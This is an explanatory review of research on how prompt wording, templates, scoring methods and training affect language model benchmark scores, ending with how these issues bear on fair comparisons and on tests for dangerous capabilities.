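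Judge models are also sensitive to prompt wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how often 25 judges repeated their verdicts when their instructions were reworded and when they stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by 0.057 or less on the others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts on several questions, but the test had only ten questions, and one prompt added step-by-step instructions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a milder effect. A judge with a modified prompt gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations, while different judge models agreed with it on 77% to 90%.

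Hua and colleagues used one judging prompt per benchmark, with small adjustments between benchmarks. A poor judging prompt could therefore raise or lower the scores for all 12 templates together without affecting the standard deviation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. Changing the judge hardly affected the other models' figures.

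Comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than rating a conversation, and model judges do it well. Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 437,508 replies that GPT-5.4 had already graded, and the two agreed on 99.6%. People also checked GPT-5.4's verdicts on 120 replies chosen for being hard to grade, and found 113 correct.

A reference answer is less of a safeguard on more complex tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had judges assess sequences of software commands and compared their verdicts with a program's. Showing the judges the correct sequence reduced agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judge separate criteria for each part of the assessment improved agreement by up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and model. For another combination the gain was smaller, and agreement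 fell on hard requests.

A judge that ignores the form of an answer does not measure whether the model followed the requested format. That is appropriate for a test of knowledge, and Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks had format as a goal. But if a program will read the model's replies, a correct answer in the wrong form may be useless. An evaluator can report both correctness and format by having a judge decide whether each answer is correct and separately counting the replies that broke the format.

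No scoring method can recover an answer that the model never gave. In the cybersecurity audit, the template for the CyberMetric benchmark ended by asking for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. The model Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, while the median score of the unaffected models was 91.9%. Gemma 4 copied the placeholder 404 times. Removing the placeholder restored proper answers from all four affected models. In this case the template changed what the models wrote, although their knowledge of cybersecurity stayed the same.

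Settings outside the prompt can also produce scores near zero. RedSage-Bench stopped Qwen3.6 at its first line break, which came before the answer, and the model scored 0%. Without that stop, and with enough room to finish its reasoning, it scored 85.9%. SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. The scoring program then searched the error messages for letters and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

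## Why wordings with the same meaning get different answers

Better scoring removes only some prompt sensitivity. In a study by Hua and colleagues, students graded Gemma 2's answers to GPQA by hand, and for almost half of the questions, whether the answer was marked correct still depended on the prompt template. Researchers have proposed several causes for the remaining sensitivity, and more than one could contribute. Some experiments changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, while others found only a correlation.

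### Familiar wording

A phrasing that was common in a model's training data may work better than a rare one. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested this idea with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)] ÷ n)

If a model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 10%, the perplexity is 10.

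Perplexity is a stand-in for how often a phrasing occurred in training. Gonen and colleagues first searched the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta, for their 108 prompts for AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic. Only nine appeared word for word, too few to analyze. They then computed the perplexity of each prompt with 1,000 different items filled in, leaving out the answer. All the prompts ended with the list of possible topics, yet the accuracy of OPT 175B varied widely:

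| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What is the most accurate label for this news article? | 71.2% |
| What is the best way to describe this article? | 68.2% |
| What is this article about? | 52.4% |
| What is this piece of news regarding? | 40.9% |

Across all the AG News prompts, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable prompts generally did much better. The correlation was weaker on other tasks. For Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size, it was negative on all seven classification tasks, but for OPT 175B it was slightly positive on two of them. When Gonen and colleagues used the three lowest-perplexity prompts for each task, average accuracy was only about two points higher than with their handwritten prompts.

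This evidence is correlational, and predictable prompts may also be clearer. The best prompt in the table uses the word "label", which fits the list of topics after it better than "regarding" does. Familiarity also can't explain why models do best with different prompts. On average, OPT 175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

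*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) comes closer to testing exposure, because it separates instructions that models saw in training from new ones. The researchers collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students in language processing and tested the Flan, Alpaca and T0 families. The models did consistently worse with instructions they had not seen. The new instructions may have been harder to follow, but that can't be the whole reason, because the models lost modestly less on new wordings when the researchers added a training penalty for giving different output probabilities to two wordings of the same instruction.

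### Shallow use of the instruction

A template can work for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports on models that learned natural language inference from a few labelled examples, with more than 30 templates and 13 sets of answer words. Some templates were misleading, and others were irrelevant, as a hypothetical template asking whether the premise is about sport would be. The models often learned just as fast with these templates as with sensible ones, and the choice of answer words mattered more than what the template said.

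The experiment changed the templates directly, so its result is reliable for that setting. But a model can learn the task from labelled examples whatever the template's wording, and a zero-shot test has no such examples. The researchers' zero-shot results with instruction-tuned models were mixed. Newer models clearly respond to some differences in meaning, such as that between "creature" and "organism" in Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's test.

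### Vague requests

A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open what the task is or what counts as a valid answer. An evaluator who already knows the task may see two such prompts as equivalent, but a model has to infer the intended task and valid answers from each prompt's wording.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts per dataset, which contained no instruction, with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. They used AG News, MMLU and SST2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. These are average accuracies for four combinations of base model and test, scored by rank classification, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

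| Model and test | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST2 | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST2 | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B, AG News | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Instructions helped a lot in the first two rows and hurt in the last two, so vagueness can't account for all of the variation. The benefit was much clearer when the models wrote out their answers. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.2% on SST2 with minimal prompts and 91.3% with instructions. Minimal prompts often led models to continue the text, for example by describing the film further, so their replies contained no label to extract.

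Pecher and colleagues also found that, with minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the four AG News labels a combined probability of about 0.06%, compared with 32% when the prompt contained instructions. They argue that choosing the largest of such small probabilities is close to random, but their results don't fully support this. The minimal prompts that gave the labels the least probability still averaged 66% accuracy, well above the 25% expected from guessing and slightly above the average for prompts with instructions.

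To find where the correct answer is lost, researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. In the middle layers, probes could usually recover the correct label about as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. This suggests that vague wording mainly interferes with the step where the model turns its internal state into an output. However, a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can find information that the model itself may not use. Probe accuracy fell to around chance in the last layers, but this result is doubtful because the model computes its own answer from the last layer in an almost linear step and often scored far above chance.

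Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. Underspecified prompts were twice as likely to do worse after a change of model or wording, and their accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20%. But listing every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models have a limited ability to follow many at once.

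The largest study of vagueness is *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction ten times, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation in score between versions (R² = 0.70), a relationship Xie and colleagues call a scaling law.

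Part of the relationship between lower averages and more variation is arithmetic, because a single failure produces both. If all 11 versions of an instruction score 95, the average is 95 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them scores 20, the average falls to 88 and the standard deviation rises to almost 22. Many of the rewrites were also not equivalent to the original, since some added irrelevant background, hedging or typing errors.

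Xie and colleagues found that high-scoring, stable instructions contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". But they compared different tasks, and such words may just be common in tasks with clear answers. Their follow-up is better evidence because it changed the prompts. Using a program to add technical terms and explicit directions reduced the variation in scores on programming tasks by 40.7% without lowering the average. Some of that stability may come from narrower requests. One of their examples changes "fix the code" to "debug the implementation based on syntax standards", which no longer clearly covers logic errors.

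### How far apart two prompts are inside the model

Each layer of a language model passes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, to the next. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the layers above a given point as a function f. Its input is the hidden state h, and its output is the log-probability of a particular next token, such as the correct answer letter. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly straight, so

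f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which f changes with each number in h₀. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which puts an approximate limit on the difference:

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ length of g × length of (h₁ − h₀)

If the two hidden states are close together, or the gradient is small, the prompts must give the token similar probabilities. If the limit is large, the probabilities can differ but don't have to. For example, if the gradient were (0.3, −0.4) and the hidden states differed by (2, 1), the limit would be the gradient's length times the distance between the states, 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.12, but the estimated change would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

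Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank along the way, but the limit still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison instead brought pictures of the same class closer together over much of its depth. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models don't cluster prompts with the same meaning.

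The distances for the language models can't be compared directly with those for the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of one, so their distances could never exceed 2. A distance of 70 means that they did not scale the language models' hidden states this way, so some of the growth may come from the hidden states getting longer rather than pointing in different directions.

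They also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer and let the model finish. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC, the log-probability of the correct letter differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, so the letter was about 12 times as probable with one prompt as with the other. Swapping the hidden states a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, and swapping them three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. The result shows that the difference passes through the hidden states, but a prompt has no other way to affect the output, and a late swap leaves little computation in which the prompts could still differ. Liu and Chu take the result as proof that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity, but it is weaker evidence than that, and it doesn't explain why the hidden states move apart.

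### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. They mask the words of a question and its options in every possible combination and record v, the log-odds of the correct answer, each time. For two words, the interaction is

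I(a, b) = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

One example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. If the score v were 2.0 with both words, 0.3 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction would be 1.5, the part of the score that appears only when both words are present. The interaction for a larger group also comes from adding and subtracting the scores of its subsets.

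In one test, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its answer from dogs, which was correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that had supported the correct answer now counted slightly against it.

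When a format change altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most of these interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so a model that gives the same answer to two templates may be closer to changing it than its accuracy suggests.

Qin and colleagues turned this into a score that averages the relative change in each important interaction. The score can range from 0 to 2, and across 50 open models it ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than their base versions, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than models that use all their parameters. Adding solved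 examples to the prompt also lowered the score, and the first example accounted for most of the drop. These patterns held when the researchers replaced the format changes with paraphrases and reordered instructions. Sensitivity fell mainly in interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words stayed unstable.

Only the last of these four comparisons changed one thing and kept the model the same. The others compare existing models, which can differ in many ways. The interactions also describe the model's behaviour rather than its workings. They add up to the model's score whatever function it computes, so their sum is no evidence that the model computes its answer from them. The measure also gives every reversal of sign the maximum of 2, even if an interaction moves only from 0.11 to −0.01 on a scale where the strongest is 1.

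### What training changes

The developers of T0 tested the effect of variety in training prompts more cleanly, by varying the number of templates per dataset while keeping model size and the number of training steps the same. Training on one template per dataset substantially improved accuracy on new tasks compared with no instruction tuning, but it did not reliably make scores less dependent on the prompt. Adding more templates raised the median score and narrowed the spread across prompts on most datasets, so variety in training reduces prompt sensitivity. The developers of FLAN, a similar model, found that extra templates made almost no difference. T0's developers suspected that this was because FLAN's templates were less varied.

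*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, examined this kind of training item by item. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. For each test set, Sadrieh compared two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst template for each item, averaged over the items. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst template for the whole test set.

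interaction share = 1 − global gap ÷ local gap

Suppose a test has two items and two templates. If a model answers both items correctly with one template and both incorrectly with the other, the two gaps are equal and the share is 0. If it answers a different item correctly with each template, both templates score 50%, so the global gap is zero and the share is 100%. The share averaged 54% over models and test sets, so more than half of the gap on a typical item depended on how that item combined with the template and would not show up in a comparison of total scores. On HellaSwag the share was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every item.

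A high share can come from guessing as well as from certain templates suiting certain items. A model that guesses will get different items right with each template, which produces a large local gap and a small global one. This may be why the share was above 70% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test. The share also fell from 66% in the smallest Qwen model to 41% in the largest.

Sadrieh then looked at how the templates affect training. For every example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. In the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two phrasings of the same examples produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters. With five unrelated gradients, chance would produce a disagreement on 94%. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so the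 model mostly learned similar things from the different phrasings. Averaging the gradients still cancelled about a fifth of their strength.

To test whether this conflict matters, Sadrieh changed how training combines the gradients. The new method drops the smallest values, picks the direction with the most total weight for each parameter, and averages only the gradients that agree with it. In the two small models, this roughly halved the variation between templates on single items, but the gap between the best and worst template for a whole test set hardly changed. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. These results show that conflicting gradients cause some prompt sensitivity in small models, but their role in large ones is unknown.

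The thesis also bears on Liu and Chu's account. Across training methods, models tended to be more accurate when their hidden states were more alike for rewordings of the same item than for different items. Sadrieh trained the two small models to increase that similarity directly. The similarity rose sharply, but the variation between templates did not shrink, and the Qwen model's average score fell by 4.4 points. Similar hidden states may therefore be correlated with better performance without causing it.

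Sadrieh also failed to find one good training template for each dataset. The two small models shared a best template on only about 30% of the datasets, compared with the roughly one in six expected by chance with around six templates. Training on the supposed best templates made the small Llama model worse. Training on all the templates beat every method that used only one, although each added template helped less than the one before.

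## Why several prompts are a fairer test than one

Different models do best with different wordings, and nobody can reliably predict which wording will suit which model. An evaluator who uses a single template therefore can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or from the template. The argument for using several prompts starts from this ambiguity:

1. A model that has an ability will show it only if the prompt gets the model to use it.
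2. A wrong answer can therefore come from the prompt, so it does not show that the model lacks the ability.
3. A correct answer does show that the model has the ability.
4. The score with one prompt is therefore a lower bound. The model can do at least this much and possibly more.
5. Another prompt can raise the bound but cannot lower it.

GPT-3 scored close to chance on RTE with nine of ten templates, so the bound from one prompt can be very low.

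A model can get a question right by luck, and trying more prompts gives it more chances to do so. If a model guesses among four options with each of ten prompts, and the guesses are independent, it has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of getting a question right at least once. An evaluator who gave credit for every question the model got right with any of the ten prompts would give it a score of about 94%, even though it only guessed.

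### LAMA and the search for better templates

The lower-bound argument comes from research on how many facts a language model has learned. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which the model fills in a blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". Its largest part has 34,039 facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth or official language, with one handwritten template per relation. They tested several models, including BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The models chose from about 21,000 words, so random guesses would almost never be right. BERT-base got 31.1% of these facts right, and the larger BERT-large got 32.3%.

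Petroni and colleagues noticed that, for some relations, some templates worked better than others, and they argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. They compared this to a database that stores employment under "works-for", where a search for "is-working-for" finds nothing although the information is there. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike a database, has no list of facts to inspect. But BERT ranked the correct word among its top ten in around 60% of cases, so a better template might have needed to move that word up by only a few places.

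Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, looked for such templates. BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the correct answer, second for "DirectX is developed by ___", but it ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by ___". Jiang and colleagues collected candidate templates by taking phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and by translating templates into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts, about 950 per relation, to pick the best template or to learn how to weight each one in a combined prediction.

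| Templates | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Every row used the same models, so the gains came from the prompts and how they were combined. Some of the better templates were just more common phrasings. For example, replacing "x is a subclass of y" with "x is a type of y" raised accuracy on that relation by 22.7 points. The last row is an upper limit for these templates, not a realistic score, because it includes every answer that was correct by luck.

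### Fairness to the model, between models and to the user

A test can be unfair to the model being tested, to the other models in a comparison, or to the people who rely on the result. Several prompts can help with each problem, but the evaluator has to use them differently in each case.

A fair test of a single model has to make sure that the model understood the request. The evaluator should therefore try prompts that differ a lot, rather than close paraphrases, and judge the model by the ones that work. Jiang and colleagues found that the more two templates differed in wording, the more the facts the model got right with them tended to differ, although the correlation was only 0.25. The phrases from Wikipedia, which varied more than the paraphrases, also worked better in a weighted combination.

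In a comparison between models, the danger is that the evaluator developed the template on one of them. Jiang and colleagues also tested ERNIE, a model similar to BERT with added information about people, places and things. They learned the template weights on one model and then used them on the other:

| Templates | BERT-base | ERNIE | ERNIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 32.1% | 1.0 |
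| Weights learned on BERT-base | 39.6% | 40.5% | 0.9 |
| Weights learned on ERNIE | 39.5% | 43.8% | 4.3 |

ERNIE's lead is more than four times as large with its own weights as with BERT's. Someone who developed the prompts on BERT would have concluded that the two models were nearly equal. An evaluator can avoid this by writing a set of templates without trying them on any of the models, or by searching equally hard for good templates for each one. The first approach compares how the models respond to the same requests, and the second compares what each can do with a prompt that suits it. The models may rank differently under the two approaches.

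A test is fair to users if its score predicts the results they will get when they write their own requests. The best prompt's score is misleading, because users don't have a set of labelled questions for finding that prompt. The evaluator should instead collect wordings that resemble real requests and report both the typical score and how low the poor scores are.

Several prompts are a fairer test even though most users do not try ten wordings themselves, because ten users will write ten different requests and a single template represents at most one of them. Averaging over their wordings estimates the result for a user picked at random. Some users also rephrase a request after a bad answer, which helps only if they notice that the answer is bad. A test with one reply per question does not measure the effect of this rephrasing.

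### Choosing a prompt with labelled data

Someone who tries several prompts will be tempted to report only the best one. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that choosing the best prompt uses labels the method is supposed to do without. Researchers had reported few-shot results from a handful of solved examples after using many more to choose their prompts. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, and reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where the evaluator makes every choice using only that handful.

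One study tested how well a prompt template can be chosen using only the five solved examples included in the prompt. It used the LAMA benchmark, with an average of 12 templates per relation, and nine GPT models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. One of the selection methods was cross-validation, which leaves out each example in turn and checks how probable the model makes its answer given the other four. On average, the templates chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best template. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the choice for the smaller models.

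Using labelled data to choose prompts can also distort a comparison between models. Perez and colleagues found that a smaller model often beat a larger one when only the smaller model's prompt was chosen using many labelled examples. A reader who saw only the scores would credit the smaller model with an advantage that came from how its prompt was chosen.

In a true zero-shot test, the evaluator has no labels for choosing the prompt. Perez and colleagues point out that some published zero-shot results do not meet this standard. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a test of naming what a picture shows, but its developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. They reported that tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by 5%.

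Picking the prompt that scores best requires labelled examples from the test task, so the evaluation is no longer strictly zero-shot. An evaluator who fixes ten templates in advance and reports the median needs labels only to mark the answers. The developers of T0 reported medians for this reason. For the same reason, they used only scores on the training tasks to choose between saved versions of the model.

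An evaluator can also choose a prompt using one set of labelled items and test it on another. This gives a reasonable estimate of what the model can do with a tuned prompt, but the result isn't zero-shot because labelled items were used to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered, how they chose between them, and how many labelled examples they used to choose.

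### When the prompt supplies the answer

Problems can remain even when the two sets of items are kept separate. Jiang and colleagues chose their templates using facts outside LAMA, but such facts can still show which answers are common. In one LAMA relation, more than half of the correct answers are "French". A template that makes the model more likely to answer "French" will score well on that relation even if the model has learned nothing about the people in question.

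The gains shrank when Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight, so that "French" counted no more than a rare language. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 22.8% with the handwritten templates to 26.6% with the best weighted combination, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 without the equal weighting.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed OptiPrompt, a method that replaces the words of a template with lists of numbers and adjusts those numbers until BERT gives as many correct answers as possible on 800 training facts per relation. It raised BERT-base's score on LAMA to 48.6%. To find out how much of this score came from facts BERT had already learned, they first trained a simple classifier that did not use BERT. It used only the training facts and the words in each subject's name, and still got 24.6% of LAMA right. For example, it learned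 that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

They then ran OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's structure but random weights. Such a network has learned no facts, so any correct answer must come from what the prompt picked up from the facts it was trained on. The random network got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT on the same items. It got most of its correct answers by giving the most common answer for a relation.

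The difference between 50.8 and 19.9 doesn't measure how much BERT knows, because a prompt may exploit the training facts better with the trained BERT than with the random network. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that builds prompts from real words, got nothing right with the random network. With the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

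Zhong and colleagues therefore also split LAMA into facts that a model could guess from the training facts and facts that their control models could not:

| Template | Guessable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' paraphrases | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of the improvement is on the guessable facts. On the others, the paraphrases gained only 1.3 points over the handwritten templates, though OptiPrompt gained 8.7. BERT probably did know more than the handwritten templates showed, but much less than one would conclude from the headline scores. The split is imperfect, since BERT may know some of the guessable facts rather than guess them, and a better classifier might guess some of the others.

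Adding one word to a prompt can push a model towards a common answer. BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of people when the prompt was "X has the position of ___" and for 50.9% when it was "X has the position of a ___", although only 27.3% of them were bishops.

The results for religion show that a better template can both favor the most common answer and draw out more real knowledge. The handwritten template got 0.6% of the religions right, and a paraphrase got 59.8%. One religion is the correct answer for 54% of the subjects, so a model could have scored nearly as well by always giving that answer. But accuracy also rose from 1.4% to 35.6% on the subjects with a different religion, so the handwritten template had failed to draw out some real knowledge.

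*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, says it is still unclear how much of the gain from optimised prompts comes from knowledge that the prompts themselves add. It also says that paraphrases may work better because they are closer to the model's training text, which fits Gonen and colleagues' findings about familiar wording.

The problem is smaller for an ordinary zero-shot test. Someone who writes ten plain requests without looking at the answers can't put information from those answers into the requests. A wording may still favour one answer by accident, as "a" did with "bishop". The evaluator can check for this by comparing how often the model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct.

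### One fixed prompt for every model

Using one prompt for every model takes little compute, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. It also prevents the evaluator from favouring a model by changing the prompt after seeing the results. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports results from both a test with several prompts per task, taken from the T0 project, and EleutherAI's test, which provides only one. For the T0 test, it takes the median score across prompts for each dataset and then averages these medians over 11 datasets. For EleutherAI's test, it uses the single prompt provided.

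The main advantage of a single prompt over a fixed set of ten is that it takes less compute. The set is just as easy to repeat and gives the evaluator just as little room to choose a favorable wording. Saving compute can be a good enough reason to use one prompt when a developer only wants to check that an update hasn't broken anything, but it is a weak reason when comparing models, because the same wording can be harder for one model than for another.

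*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests language models using an idea from child psychology. A child may fail a test because the question is confusing or requires a good memory, despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

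Hu and Frank gave 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters two versions of each test. To test how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, they measured that word's probability either directly or after asking, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" The direct version matches what the model does in training, while the other also requires the model to interpret the question. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model which was more correct. In two reasoning tests, the model either wrote its answer or chose between given options.

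Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This relationship was statistically significant on three of the four tests, but it did not appear in every model family. In the Pythia models, the gap mostly stayed the same across sizes. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training. On both tests they used for this, the less demanding version revealed the ability earlier.

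A single demanding prompt can therefore exaggerate a large model's lead over a small one. The models in this experiment had no instruction tuning, so questions may have been unusually hard for them, and the gap could be smaller for chat models.

The experiment also shows a limit of using several prompts. Ten paraphrases of "Which of these sentences is more grammatical? Answer 1 or 2" all require the model to judge a sentence explicitly and connect its judgement to a number. If the model can't do that, it will fail with all ten. Varying what the model has to do is therefore more useful than varying only the wording.

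### Competence and performance

The lower-bound argument applies an older distinction from linguistics and psychology. Noam Chomsky separated competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models without assuming that the models have humanlike knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

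Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or do badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that language models can succeed without competence, but neglect the possibility that they fail despite having it. They call the mistake of always taking a failure as proof of inability "auxiliary oversight". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives equal weight to both possibilities, so neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has an ability. Because a model can pass a test without having the ability, step 3 of the lower-bound argument needs controls such as those of Zhong and colleagues.

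Comparisons between language models and people can also depend on the prompt. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined a finding that people handle nested sentences better than models do. After an opening such as "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees", the model has to prefer "visits" to "visit", even though the plural "trees" comes immediately before the verb. In the original study, people received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models received only the beginning of the sentence.

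Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in the same way, with nothing before each item, and it did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. Lampinen then put two simpler grammatical sentences before each item, including "The computer that the children build is fancy." With these, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the people in every condition. A version with 7 billion parameters also did better than the people.

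Lampinen suggests that a model trained on the internet has no reason to predict careful grammar in a sentence without context, since its training data also includes hurried forum comments. The example sentences make correct grammar a better prediction. The comparison between people and models isn't exact, because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences, while the models were given English and predicted the next word. Still, the original result was poor evidence that the models could not process such sentences.

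Additional zero-shot prompts might not have corrected that result. Lampinen also tried instructions without example sentences, and they helped less. A model that fails with every zero-shot wording may still succeed with a few examples, so its failure shows only that it can't do the task zero-shot.

However, if researchers can blame any failure on the prompt, no result can show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute in which this matters. Webb and colleagues had found that language models did as well as people on puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly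 without running code.

Researchers can test whether counting is the obstacle by letting the model run code to count. If its score recovers, counting was probably the problem. If the score stays low, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability being tested. Similarly, someone who blames the prompt template for a failure should be able to produce a reasonable template with which the model succeeds. After many varied templates have failed, inability becomes the better explanation, though it is never certain.

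### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Poor elicitation in these tests makes a model look safer than it is, so its developer may release it with too few safeguards. The developer also has less reason to look for a better prompt than in an ordinary benchmark, where poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is.

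Some objections to searching for the best prompt don't apply when the aim is to measure what an attacker could do with a model, which a true zero-shot score would not show. An attacker may well try hundreds of wordings and can often recognise success without an answer key, for example by running the code. The evaluator should therefore be free to use feedback from failed attempts to improve the prompt. The best result matters more than the median, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

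Ten failures are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 5% of the wordings an attacker might try would work. The chance that ten wordings drawn at random would all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator's ten paraphrases could miss the working wordings even more often, because paraphrases tend to resemble each other.

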